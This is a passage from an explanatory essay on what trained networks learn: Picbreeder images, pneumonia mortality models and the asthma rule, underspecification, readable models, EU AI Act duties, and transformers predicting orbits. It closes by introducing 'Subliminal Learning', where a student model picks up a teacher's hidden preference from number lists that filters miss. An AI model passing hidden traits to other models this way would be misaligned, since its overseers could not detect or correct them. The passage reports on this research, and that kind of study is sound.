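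The comparison covers a very small domain of three pictures, each network draws only one of them, and people judged by eye whether a change was meaningful. Visitors had also spent many generations choosing networks whose mutated offspring looked good, so it is not very surprising that small changes to the survivors also look good. Kumar and colleagues suspect that language models have the same disorder, and point to odd failures such as GPT-3 adding up pencils and pens correctly but not chickens and ducks. Such failures are evidence about outputs and could have other causes. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that training on much more data might produce better organisation.

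Later work has made the contrast less stark. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) reran Picbreeder with AI models choosing the pictures. Changing single weights in one of the resulting skull networks mostly left a recognisable skull, but the changes did not correspond neatly to features such as eyes or a mouth. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) stopped judging networks by eye and instead measured the share of non-zero weights they could alter while an AI model still recognised the object. They found that gradient descent can produce partly organised networks, but only with certain patterns of connections and at a depth that varies from picture to picture. Their score is rough because it counts a weight with no visible effect as a success.

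Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, who include two of Kumar's co-authors, changed the training itself in *Are UFOs Real?* (2026). They added a second network that tries to compress the activity of the hidden units, and penalised the main network when the compression failed. Regular patterns are easier to compress, so the penalty favours regular units. They trained two networks to draw the Picbreeder butterfly, one with the penalty and one without. The pictures are nearly identical, but the hidden units of the network trained with the penalty follow the butterfly's symmetry much more closely.

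## Models that predict death from pneumonia

For exclusive-or and the skull picture, researchers could check a network against the right output for every input. Doctors predicting how a patient will fare have only the records of past patients, and a model that fits those records well can still give dangerous advice. Researchers in Pittsburgh ran into this problem in the 1990s while studying pneumonia.

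### Eight ways to predict survival

The project aimed to find as many pneumonia patients as possible whom doctors could safely treat at home, which would save money and be more comfortable for people with mild cases. Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, compared eight methods of predicting which patients would survive. They used the records of 14,199 adults treated at 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988, about 11 per cent of whom died. Each record held 46 facts, such as the patient's age, whether they had asthma, blood test results and findings from a chest X-ray. The researchers built the models from 9,847 of the patients' records and tested them on the other 4,352.

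One method was logistic regression, a standard tool in medicine, which adds up weighted facts about a patient and converts the total into a probability. Another found the 400 most similar patients in the training data and reported the share who had died. The neural network had eight hidden units and about 600 weights, and took a day to train.

Cooper and colleagues compared the models by counting deaths among the patients each model rated safest. Among the safest 30 per cent or so, the death rate was below 1.5 per cent for every model. From the safest 10 per cent up to the safest 60 per cent, the death rates differed by at most one percentage point between models. Cooper and colleagues estimated that it would take between 27,000 and 2.6 million patients to show reliably that another model differed from logistic regression.

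The network did better on a different measure. Rich Caruana, who had worked on the original project, returned to it two decades later in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), which used the AUC. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The network scored about 0.02 higher than logistic regression on these patients, and 0.86 compared with 0.77 on another set of pneumonia data. The team still considered the networks too risky to use on real patients.

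### The asthma rule

The reason came from one of the other methods, a program that learns rules. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes how it first generates many rules, such as "if systolic blood pressure is below 60, predict high risk". A second program then selects some of them, and when the selected rules conflict over a patient, it adds up the strengths of the rules on each side.

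Which model to select depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. When Ambrosino and colleagues counted both kinds equally, the rules classified 90 per cent of the test patients correctly, but only because they labelled nearly everyone low-risk, including 422 of the 451 who died. When they counted a death among the "low-risk" patients as 30 times worse than a needless "high-risk" label, the rules labelled 35 per cent of patients low-risk, and 1 per cent of those died, which was the limit the project's doctors had set. These rules classified only 45 per cent of all patients correctly, so selecting by accuracy alone would have ruled them out.

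Caruana and colleagues report that the program learned from one of the pneumonia datasets that patients with asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. Doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the rule matched the records because patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, which was so effective that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. If doctors had used the rule to send patients with asthma home, those patients would have missed the care that had lowered their risk.

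Neither of the two 1990s papers mentions the rule, so the story depends on the later account. Nautilus' *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable?* adds a detail in its retelling by attributing the intensive care to hospital policy, which Caruana and colleagues do not. However, both early papers state the assumption that the rule violates, which is that a patient with a very low risk of dying in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. The assumption was necessary because their data covered only people in hospital.

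Testing on the remaining 4,352 patients could not have exposed the problem. The people with asthma in that group had received the same intensive care, so rating them low-risk improved a model's score.

Caruana and colleagues could delete the asthma rule from the rule-based model, and they could correct the same pattern in logistic regression by changing one weight. They were certain that the neural network had learned it too, and they knew of ways to correct that, such as retraining the network without the asthma patients. They worried more about patterns nobody had thought of. Pregnant women with pneumonia might also receive extra care, for example, and a network that had learned that pregnancy lowers risk might advise against admitting them. The team decided to go forward only with models people could read, such as logistic regression.

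Caruana and colleagues do not report checking whether the network had learned the asthma pattern. They could easily have checked by switching the asthma input from "yes" to "no" for the patients who had asthma and seeing whether the predicted risk went up. This test needs only the network's outputs, but someone has to suspect asthma first. A doctor who suspects nothing can find the problem by reading a list of rules, at least if the list is short. In the 1997 comparison, the rule-based models had 204 rules on average, and the prediction for a patient could depend on several of them at once, so a doctor could understand every rule and still not know what the whole set would predict.

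### Risk as a set of curves

Caruana and colleagues later tried to get the accuracy of a complex model in a form that doctors could check. They used a generalised additive model, which has a separate curve for each fact about the patient and adds up the values:

score = b + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(temperature) + …

probability of death = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

In logistic regression, each of these curves is a straight line. In the additive model, they can take almost any shape because the training program builds them from many small decision trees, which split patients into groups at cut-off values such as an age of 67. After fitting the single curves, the program looked for pairs of facts that together account for some of the remaining error. It added a two-dimensional chart for each of the 10 most useful pairs, out of 1,035 possible, which brought the model to 56 terms. The error bars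 on each curve show how much the results varied when the program repeated the training on 100 random samples of the patients.

The constant b is about −2.2, which on its own corresponds to a 10 per cent risk of death. For a 40-year-old, the age curve contributes −0.27, so if every other term is zero, the score is about −2.47 and the risk is 7.8 per cent. At 86, age contributes +0.35, and a fever above 41.5 °C contributes at least +1. A patient of 86 with such a fever, again with every other term zero, has a score of at least −0.85 and a risk of about 30 per cent or more. Apart from the ten charts for pairs, each fact contributes the same amount whatever else the record contains, which makes the model readable, unlike a network with several layers.

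The additive model was no less accurate than the other methods tested. Its AUC was 0.858, against 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 and 0.849 for two methods that combine large numbers of decision trees. The comparison did not include a neural network, but the AAAS abstract *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, for a later talk on the same work, reports that the additive model was as accurate as the best neural networks from the 1990s.

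The curves clearly showed the asthma pattern and two others not found in the original project. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk. Caruana and colleagues suspected the reason was the same as for asthma, that these patients get care sooner and get more of it.

Other curves revealed oddities in the data. The heart-rate curve was flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute because no patient had a recorded rate in that range. The hospitals' database stored both normal and missing values as zero, and 91 per cent of patients had a zero. The age curve was flat up to 50 and rose steeply from 66 to 90, with small jumps at 67 and 86. The first jump might reflect retirement and a change of health insurance. Caruana and colleagues wondered whether the second arose because doctors treat patients over 85 differently or was an accident of the model.

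The same method produced a model that was harder to read on a larger problem, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The model used 3,956 facts about each patient and had more than 4,000 terms. It was about as accurate as the best alternative, but Caruana and colleagues showed only the six most important terms for each of three patients. Those terms are useful to a doctor treating one of those patients, but showing them would not have revealed an unexpected asthma rule among the other terms.

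### What a curve leaves out

The additive model's asthma curve accurately shows how the model behaves, and the model accurately fits the records, but the curve is the wrong guide for deciding whether to send a patient home. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 11 per cent of all pneumonia patients in hospital die, that 5 per cent of those with asthma die when they get intensive care, and that 20 per cent of those with asthma would die at home. The curve correctly shows a lower risk for patients with asthma, because 5 per cent is below 11 per cent. But a doctor deciding whether to send one of them home needs the 20 per cent figure, and no one can calculate it from the records, because they contain no patients with asthma who stayed at home.

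A curve shows what is associated with death in the data, but not why. Caruana and colleagues give several possible reasons for a bump in a curve: a real effect, chance, or a link with another fact, which the hospitals may not have recorded. The curves also depend on each other, so removing a fact and retraining the model changes the curves for related facts. Dropping asthma from the data might therefore not remove the whole asthma pattern, because the records also include wheezing and chronic lung disease, which could carry part of it.

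Repairing the finished model takes judgement as well. Setting the asthma curve to zero treats asthma as harmless, when doctors believe it is dangerous. Redrawing the curve to raise the risk requires a number from outside the data. The asthma curve attracted attention only because it contradicted what doctors already knew, so a misleading curve that matched their expectations would probably have stayed in the model.

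### Equally accurate models that disagree

The asthma pattern was in the records, so any accurate model was likely to learn it. Models can also go wrong where the records don't determine the right prediction, because the same training and testing allow many different functions. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2022), first posted in 2020, made this problem widely known as underspecification.

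The researchers trained the same architecture several times on the same data, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights, among other things. They confirmed that the models scored about the same on an ordinary test, then gave them a "stress test" on something the ordinary test did not cover. In one case, they trained ten models to detect an eye disease from retinal scans. On scans from a type of camera not in the training data, the models' scores varied significantly more than on the ordinary test (p = 0.007). In another case, 15 models predicted kidney injury from hospital records with nearly equal scores. When the researchers altered the test records, decisions changed for different patients in different models.

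The pneumonia project had shown signs of this. Five of its models each listed the 30 per cent of test patients with the lowest predicted risk, and 31 people on these lists had died. Only one of the 31 was on all five lists, and 12 were on just one, so the choice between equally good models could decide whether a patient is sent home. Cooper and colleagues saw the differences between the lists as a reason to try combining the models, and the combinations did about as well as the best single models.

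Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) measured how common such disagreements are in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*. They trained 1,500 networks on five kinds of medical image, including X-rays, blood cells and breast ultrasounds. For each combination of images and architecture, they trained a group of 50 networks that differed only in the starting weights of the last layer. In the main experiment, which used 1,000 of the networks, only two were less accurate than the best network in their group by a statistically significant margin. Yet the networks in every group disagreed about some images, from 1.2 per cent of the blood cells with one architecture to 50 per cent of the breast ultrasounds with another.

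The 50 per cent includes every image on which even one of the 50 networks disagreed with the rest, so two networks picked at random would disagree much less often. Also, "statistically indistinguishable" does not always mean equally good. On the breast ultrasounds, the accuracy of one group of networks varied by up to 16 percentage points, and the test still could not separate them, which suggests that there were too few images to tell whether some were better. A hospital with the same few images would have no sound basis for choosing between them.

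Greater accuracy reduces disagreement, since models that make fewer mistakes can disagree on fewer images. When Lockfisch and colleagues moved to a network with almost four times as many weights, accuracy on the ultrasounds rose from 84.7 to 89.1 per cent, and the share of images on which all 50 networks agreed rose by about 13 percentage points. On the chest X-rays, the larger network was no more accurate and total disagreement hardly changed, but about 5 per cent of the images moved between the stable and unstable groups.

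Medical records show similar effects. *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence* compared models for deep vein thrombosis, a kind of blood clot, and found that models that ranked patients about equally well could give the same person markedly different risks, even though they used only a few facts. The difference matters less when doctors need only a yes or no. In *Loss function influence on hyperparameter optimization for observational healthcare prediction models*, many models differed strongly in the risks they gave individuals, but would still have put more than 70 per cent of patients in the same category.

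A decision is hard to justify to the person it affects when an equally accurate model would have decided the other way. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) gives the example of a loan that one model refuses and another would grant. One remedy is to have a group of models vote. Another is to find the cases where two models differ most and correct the models on those cases, an approach that *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025) develops further. Lockfisch and colleagues recommend using several networks and sending the cases on which the networks disagree to a doctor.

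Comparing the predictions of several models would not have helped with asthma. If every model learns the same misleading pattern, they all make the same wrong prediction, and the patient is sent home. Lockfisch and colleagues also found images that all 50 networks got wrong in the same way.

### The case for readable models

Caruana (2017) said in a talk that a model with an AUC of 0.95, trained on a million patients, would not be safe to use unless an expert could understand and edit it first. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, goes further and argues that high-stakes decisions call for models that people can read from the start.

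An alternative is to keep the opaque model and add an explanation afterwards. Rudin objects that several explanations may fit. "Do you just pick the one you 'want' to be correct?" she asked in Nautilus. Her worry is reasonable, since even one small exclusive-or network has thousands of valid interpretations. An explanation simpler than the model may also be wrong about some inputs, possibly including the patients for whom the model is dangerous.

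Her argument is stronger because many different models can fit the same data about equally well. There is a fair chance that at least one of them is readable, and little or no accuracy would be lost by choosing it. In the 2015 comparison on the pneumonia data, for example, the most accurate model was also one whose asthma curve anyone could find and change. On this view, people who want to use an opaque model on patients should first show that they looked for a readable one and that it did worse.

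This is persuasive for data like the pneumonia records, but sometimes the readable model is worse. On the project's other dataset, logistic regression had an AUC of 0.77 when 0.86 was available. Out of every 100 pairs of one patient who died and one who survived, it ranked about nine more the wrong way round than the better model did. Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005), in a later study from the same project, *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, considered it important to find models that predict as well as possible. A better readable model might have closed the gap, as the additive model did on the first dataset, but none was available in the 1990s. Some users accept lower accuracy, such as an insurance company, described in Nautilus, that chose a set of rules over a more accurate neural network because its staff could relate to the rules.

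Rudin's view is harder to defend for images and text. Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?* reports the opinion of computer scientists that transparent methods may work well when someone has already described a problem as a set of facts, but are weaker at extracting the facts from raw data. A doctor can interpret a curve showing how risk depends on age, but not one showing how it depends on the brightness of one pixel, because the same pixel may show a rib in one X-ray and a lung in the next. This problem didn't arise for the pneumonia models because their inputs included "lung infiltrate" and "chest mass", which a person had already identified in the X-ray and written down.

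### Trust from testing

Some people think it is a mistake to demand that a model be understood. Pierre Baldi, a machine-learning researcher, pointed out in Scientific American that everyone trusts their own brain without knowing how it works. In 2021, the philosopher Juan Durán and the bioethicist Karin Jongsma developed this idea more carefully for medicine, arguing that doctors can be justified in trusting an opaque system if there is good evidence that it reliably gives correct results. Such evidence can come from checks of the software, tests under varied conditions, the system's past record and expert judgement. They added that a trustworthy result doesn't by itself settle what a doctor should do for the patient.

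Medicine already relies on testing without full understanding to some extent, since doctors prescribe drugs that have passed trials even when nobody fully understands how they act. But the argument for relying on tests depends on what the tests cover. The pneumonia network's good results on 4,352 patients outside its training data were no evidence that people with asthma could safely be sent home.

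Cooper and colleagues proposed a much better test. Some doctors, chosen at random, would have the model's advice when deciding where to treat a patient, and others would not. If the doctors with the advice sent more patients home and their patients did at least as well, that would be evidence for using the model, whether or not anyone understood it. A trial like this measures what happens when people act on the predictions, so in principle it could detect the asthma problem, but only through harm to the patients with asthma whom doctors sent home during the trial. For a smaller group, such as pregnant women, there might be too few patients for the harm to show up in the results.

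The trial's designers could check each group separately and watch the most vulnerable patients closely, but they would need to know which groups to check. A readable model can help with this, even for someone who accepts Durán and Jongsma's argument. Its curves for asthma, chronic lung disease and chest pain show which patients to check first. When no readable model is good enough to use, one trained on the same records as the opaque model could still identify groups to check, although the opaque model might also have learned something that the readable one doesn't show.

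### The legal duty to explain

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires less than Rudin calls for. Article 13 requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it properly. The makers must also supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy and limitations and, where applicable, information that helps to explain its output.

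Article 86 gives a person the right to ask for an explanation when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems and the decision significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act's list of these systems includes ones that sort emergency patients by urgency, but Article 86 does not cover a medical device that counts as high-risk only under product-safety law.

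The 2024 text set a starting date of 2 August 2026 for Article 86, and for Article 13 where it applies to the listed uses. For products such as medical devices, it set the Article 13 starting date at 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the Article 13 duties to December 2027 at the latest for the listed uses and August 2028 for products, so the dates in the original text are not reliable on their own.

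Neither article bans opaque models, but a hospital might struggle to show that it had explained the main elements of its decision if it could say only that a network had rated the patient low-risk.

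## Networks that predict planetary orbits

In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler worked out that every planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus. His rules predicted the planets' positions very well, but they applied only to orbits. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a force that pulls the planet and the sun together:

F = G·m₁·m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. The same law explains the tides and the fall of an apple.

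Kepler predicted planetary orbits without Newton's law of gravitation, so a network might also predict them without it. Researchers can check whether a network uses the law, because they know it governs the simulated orbits. Nobody could, by contrast, look up what would have happened to a pneumonia patient at home.

### Ten million solar systems

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets. They left out the planets' pull on each other, which is tiny. They then trained a 109-million-parameter transformer, the kind of network behind present-day language models. For each system, it received a long list of positions, recorded every week or every six months, and learned to predict the next position from the earlier ones. It never received masses, speeds or forces.

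Vafa and colleagues had the network predict positions the way a language model predicts words, by choosing from a fixed vocabulary. They divided each axis into 7,000 bins, which together span 100 times the distance from the Earth to the sun, and the network chose one bin for x and one for y.

On systems outside the training data, the predictions had an R² above 0.9999. R² is the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for, so 1 is a perfect fit. This figure slightly overstates how good the network is, because a planet moves so little in a week that predicting no movement is already quite accurate. But the network's squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of the no-movement prediction one step ahead, and about 1,000 times smaller 100 steps ahead.

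### The inductive bias probe

Vafa and colleagues then tested how the network generalises when it learns something new from a few examples. A physicist would generalise from the state of the system, meaning the masses, relative positions and relative velocities, because two solar systems in the same state will behave identically whatever their history. They argue that if the network has learned Newtonian mechanics, it should also generalise from the state. They call their test an inductive bias probe.

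The probe is easiest to follow in a much simpler world that they also studied. A walker starts at position 1 on a line of five positions, and a sequence lists its moves: left, right or stay. "Right, right, left" and "stay, stay, right" both end at position 2. The position is the state. After training a network to predict legal moves, the researcher proceeds as follows:

1. Give each state a random label, 0 or 1.
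2. Fine-tune a copy of the network on 100 sequences and the labels of their states.
3. Record the copy's outputs on other sequences.
4. Repeat this 100 times with new random labels, starting from the original network each time.
5. Compare the outputs for pairs of sequences.

The comparison gives two scores. A network respects state if it gives the same output to sequences that end in the same state, and it distinguishes state if it tends to give different outputs to sequences that end in different states. Both scores are needed because a network that always gives the same output respects state perfectly but distinguishes nothing. A perfect score is 1, and 0 is no better than chance. On the line of five positions, the transformer scored 0.48 for respecting state and 0.68 for distinguishing it. The LSTM, an older type of network that reads a sequence step by step, scored 0.78 and 0.92.

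For orbits, Vafa and colleagues used random weighted sums of the six numbers that make up the state as labels, because those numbers are continuous and random labels of 0 and 1 would not work. They compared the fine-tuned networks with an "oracle", a simple model that receives the state directly. When the oracle gives two orbits similar outputs, a network that generalises from state should too. The transformer often gave similar outputs to orbits in very different states, and different outputs to orbits in very similar states.

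### Five formulas for gravity

Vafa and colleagues also tested the network on force itself. They fine-tuned it on the planets of our own solar system, with the true force given for 1 per cent of the positions, and its predictions for the remaining positions were poor. They then fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems. A program searched for a short formula that would reproduce the predictions from m₁, m₂ and r. It did this for five samples and returned five formulas, including:

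cos(cos(2.19·m₁))

sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁)

cos(cos(e^m₂))

None of the five resembles Newton's law, and two of these three don't contain the distance. When the same program searched an oracle's predictions, it found the correct law all five times.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. But each of the five samples consisted of 1,000 points drawn at random from the predictions of the same fine-tuned network, and a network with fixed weights computes a single function, whichever points are selected. The formulas more likely differ because no short formula fits the network's predictions well. That is still evidence against the network having learned Newton's law, which is short and which the program could find.

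The oracle also had the advantage of receiving the masses, while the network had to work from positions. An orbit reveals almost nothing about the mass of a light planet. Gravity pulls harder on a heavier planet, but the planet needs proportionally more force to move it, so the mass cancels out. To make the task possible, Vafa and colleagues included the force at two moments from each test system in the fine-tuning data. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both bodies move and their positions reveal the masses. The formula for this network, m₁/eʳ, at least falls with distance but is still wrong.

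### Enough of the Othello board

Othello is a two-player game on a board of 64 squares. A player places a disc to trap some of the opponent's discs in a line, and the trapped discs change colour. Vafa and colleagues trained five types of network on 20 million games, given only as lists of moves. For every type, the move the network rated most likely was legal more than 99 per cent of the time.

The inductive bias probe again gave poor results. In Othello, the state is the board. The transformer scored 0.70 for respecting the state and 0.62 for distinguishing it, while a transformer that had never trained on Othello games scored 0.71 and 0.84.

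Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned a network to output the whole board. It often got some squares wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the true one. Distinguishing between boards that allow the same moves does not help a network that only has to predict moves. The probe's results supported this explanation. The transformer's score for distinguishing boards was 0.46 when the boards allowed the same moves and 0.63 when they did not, and the other four types of network showed the same gap.

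However, training on games did give the networks much useful information about the board. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned transformers to report which colour had more discs, which depends on all 64 squares. The transformer already trained on games was right 95.6 per cent of the time, compared with 75.4 per cent for one that started from random weights. The probe is a harder test because its labels are random, so a network can do well only by recognising when two lists of moves lead to exactly the same board. A network that tracks the board only roughly could fail this test and still count discs well. Such a network might be using a collection of rough methods, like those researchers have found inside language models.

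### Two steps of memory or a hundred

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure on orbits to the 7,000 bins. The network represents each bin as a list of 768 numbers. These lists start out random, so bin 3,500 is initially no more similar to bin 3,501 than to bin 12. The network has to learn from the data which bins are neighbours.

Liu and colleagues took the trained network that Vafa and colleagues had released and tried to recover each bin's position from a weighted sum of the bin's 768 numbers. The fit was only 0.86. When they plotted a circular orbit using the recovered positions, it broke up into four blurred clouds. Without accurate distances, a network can't calculate 1/r² accurately. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this network might hold the positions in a form that a weighted sum can't recover, and its accurate predictions suggest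 that it does.

Fewer bins make the map of space easier to learn. In a simpler experiment, with a point moving back and forth along a line, Liu and colleagues found that the error of the map approximately followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 · V^1.33 / D^1.15

where V is the number of bins and D is the number of positions in the training data. By this formula, doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map.

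The network can also take coordinates as ordinary numbers instead of bins. Vafa and colleagues had found that this worked less well. Liu and colleagues found that when such a network continues an orbit from its own predictions, small errors build up until the planet falls into the sun or flies away. They solved this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, which taught the network to cope with errors. With the right amount of noise, networks that used ordinary coordinates outperformed those that used bins, whatever the amount of training data.

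The last change was to the network's memory, meaning the number of past positions it can use. Newton's law needs only two. If the star's pull gives the planet an acceleration a, and Δt is the time between positions, then

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + a·(Δt)²

Suppose a planet circles its star at a distance of 1, in units where the pull is 1/r², and that Δt is 0.2. The previous position is (0.980, −0.199) and the current one is (1, 0). Without the pull, the planet would continue in a straight line to (1.020, 0.199). The pull has strength 1 and points towards the star, so it reduces the x-coordinate by 1 × 0.2² = 0.04. The predicted position is (0.980, 0.199), correct to three decimal places.

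With 100 past positions, a network can instead do what Kepler did. If the star is at the origin, every point on the planet's ellipse satisfies

r + A·x + B·y = p

where A, B and p are constants. Three positions are enough to find them, and further positions help to average out noise. The timing of the past positions shows how fast the planet moves along the curve, so the network can extend the orbit without calculating any force.

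Liu and colleagues trained networks with different memories and tried to read both kinds of quantity from their internal values, again using weighted sums. These are the best fits they found in any layer:

| Memory | Fit for the force | Fit for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 positions | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The researchers call the network with the short memory Newtonian and the one with the long memory Keplerian. The Keplerian network made better predictions, although its internal values matched Newton's force less well. They attribute the better predictions to its method being less sensitive to noise.

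The contrast is a matter of degree, since a fit of 0.9 means each network also held a fair amount of information about the other quantity. Liu and colleagues also used easier simulations than Vafa and colleagues, giving every star the same mass so that the pull depended only on distance. In the original data, the heaviest stars had ten times the mass of the lightest, so a memory of two positions would not have been enough to determine how strongly a star pulls.

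### No free lunch

The Newtonian and Keplerian networks trained on the same kind of orbits. Newton's law implies Kepler's ellipses, and both methods give the same positions for one planet around a fixed star, so the orbits could not determine which method a network learned. That depended on the length of the network's memory, which is an example of inductive bias. The encoding also contributed to this bias, since cutting space into bins made distances harder to learn. Like the hospital records example, this is a case of underspecification.

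The no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert published in 1996, generalizes this point. Roughly, if any function could have produced the data, no learning method does better than another on average on inputs outside the training set. Suppose a learner has seen that (0, 0) gives 0 and that (0, 1) and (1, 0) give 1. The function could be exclusive-or, which gives 0 at (1, 1), or ordinary "or", which gives 1. If the two functions are equally likely, a learner that guesses 0 at (1, 1) is as likely to be right as one that guesses 1.

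Learning is still possible despite the theorem, because the functions that occur in the world are not all equally likely. Planets, for example, do not follow arbitrary paths. But a method can do well on new inputs only if it favours the sort of function that occurs. Every method favours some functions, so Vafa and colleagues designed their probe to test whether their network favours functions of the Newtonian state.

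Even data generated by Newton's law do not determine that law exactly. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Transformers for Dynamical Systems* (2025) compares a network that predicts one step at a time with a program that solves equations of motion in fixed steps. Such a network could learn a slightly altered law that reproduces the recorded positions perfectly in those steps. In the example with the circling planet, the true pull of 1 left the planet very slightly inside the circle, while a pull of 0.9967 would have put it exactly on the circle. A network that used this formula would therefore predict better with a slightly wrong force.

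### Whether fine-tuning hides the law

The argument that the original network did not use Newton's law depends on its behavior after fine-tuning, which changes the weights. The small networks with weights (1, 1) and (2, 0.5) computed the same function but gave different outputs after one more training step. Poor force predictions might therefore result more from the fine-tuning than from the rule the network used to predict orbits.

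Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue that this is what happened. They trained a copy of the orbit network, froze its weights, and fitted a weighted sum of the values in one of its later layers to the force. On 50 test sets, this sum had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.45 for a weighted sum of the raw positions, so the network's computation accounted for much of the match. After they fine-tuned the whole network on forces, the correlation between its predictions and the true force fell to 0.05. The neurons that fine-tuning had changed most now carried less information about the planet's speed and distance, but as much as before about mass.

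Internò and colleagues blame the narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass. This could plausibly explain the poor force predictions for our own solar system, which has only one star. It is less convincing as an explanation for the five strange formulas, because Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned that network on 9,000 systems with stars of varied mass.

The frozen network did not yield Newton's law in full either. When Internò and colleagues searched for a formula to reproduce the force they had read out, the best candidate was 0.1/r² plus a leftover term containing a sine. A simpler candidate, 1/(1/r + 1.16), grows with distance, whereas gravity weakens. In our solar system, the correlation fell to about 0.4 for Venus, and the strength of the force on Uranus was wrong by about 70 per cent.

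Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it was. Internò and colleagues studied networks that predicted supernova explosions rather badly. When they tried to read the energy of the gas from a frozen network, the average error was about 140 per cent. After they fine-tuned all the weights, the error fell to 18 per cent because the network had learned about energy during the test.

In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) tested how much the original training matters by varying it while keeping the fine-tuning the same. Their networks were about the same size as the original network and also used 7,000 bins, but were trained on only 100,000 systems. They scored the direction of the predicted force from 1 (correct) through 0 (at right angles) to −1 (opposite). The standard network scored 0.34 on average after fine-tuning. Another network predicted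 each planet's movement relative to its star, and had an extra training goal that linked the planet's movement to changes in the network's internal values. It scored 0.54. When the researchers doubled the star's mass without further fine-tuning, the scores fell to 0.27 and 0.41.

These figures come from one training run of each network, and 0.54 is still far from correct. But the fine-tuning was the same, so the difference must come from the earlier training. Poor transfer is evidence that a network's information is not in a form that fine-tuning can easily turn into forces, but it doesn't show that the information is absent. This matters to anyone who wants to reuse the network for other physics problems.

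### Readable but perhaps unused

Reading the force from a frozen network has the opposite weakness, since it shows that the information is present but not that the network uses it. Vafa and colleagues had already given this as a reason not to rely on read-outs. Many quantities may be readable from the same internal values, and a good fit doesn't show which of them affect the output. Some may already be readable from the input. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) reports that several properties of galaxies can be read from the model's encoding of its input, before any of its main layers have run.

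Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, trained small networks to predict the next state of pendulums, circuits, planets and other systems. They then looked inside the networks for quantities that stay constant as the system moves, such as energy. A weighted sum of internal values gave the pendulum's energy with a fit of 1.00. They could also read a planet's angular momentum, which depends on its position and velocity, with a fit of 0.99. An intervention can test whether a network uses such a quantity to make its predictions.

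They then replaced the value with one from another state, as in the causal test on the exclusive-or networks. If the network used the value, its prediction should have shifted with the replacement. The correlation was −0.01 for the pendulum's energy and 0.04 for the planet's angular momentum, so overwriting the values had almost no effect.

These networks didn't need the energy because they received the full position and velocity, which already determine the next state. When Liao and Cao trained a new output layer to report energy or a related quantity from the same frozen values, overwriting did change the output. They conclude that the training goal determines whether a network uses a quantity. The experiment with the new layer only weakly supports this, since that layer had learned to depend on exactly the information being overwritten.

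Overwriting can also miss a quantity that the network does use, because the network may store it in several places and the other copies can make up for the one that changed. Liao and Cao found signs of such duplication. For the pendulum, they checked for this by overwriting up to 16 directions at once, and the prediction still did not follow the energy.

In other models, values that researchers can read do affect the output. *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (2026) reports a direction in the internal values of three video generators that corresponded to rightward motion. Shifting the values in that direction made objects that would have rolled left roll right, much more often than prompting for rightward motion did. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026), however, reports that the directions found by read-outs in language models often have little effect on the output. Limiting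 the search to directions with a large effect gave better control over what the models wrote.

The next position depends directly on force but not on energy, so the results for energy do not show that orbit networks don't use force. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Internò and colleagues report testing this by overwriting the force. A straightforward test on the two-step network would replace the internal force value for a planet at distance 1 with the value for a planet at distance 2, where the pull is a quarter as strong. If the network uses the force as Newton's law requires, the predicted x-coordinate should change from 0.980 to about 1.010. If the prediction hardly changes, the network probably computes it in some other way or has a second copy of the force.

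Such a test is possible only because Newton's law is already known. Vafa and colleagues need a proposed state to run their probe, and Liu and colleagues point out that a read-out requires knowing what to look for. Scientists who hope a network has discovered an unknown law would have to guess at least part of that law before they could test for it.

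## Number lists that pass on a preference

Fine-tuning on forces taught the orbit network surprisingly little about force, but fine-tuning can also teach a model something that nobody can find in the data. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) reported that a language model came to favour owls after training on lists of numbers.

The researchers were studying distillation, in which one model, the student, learns to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. Companies use distillation to make cheaper models. They often filter the teacher's outputs first so that the student won't copy its faults, but a filter can only remove what it can detect.

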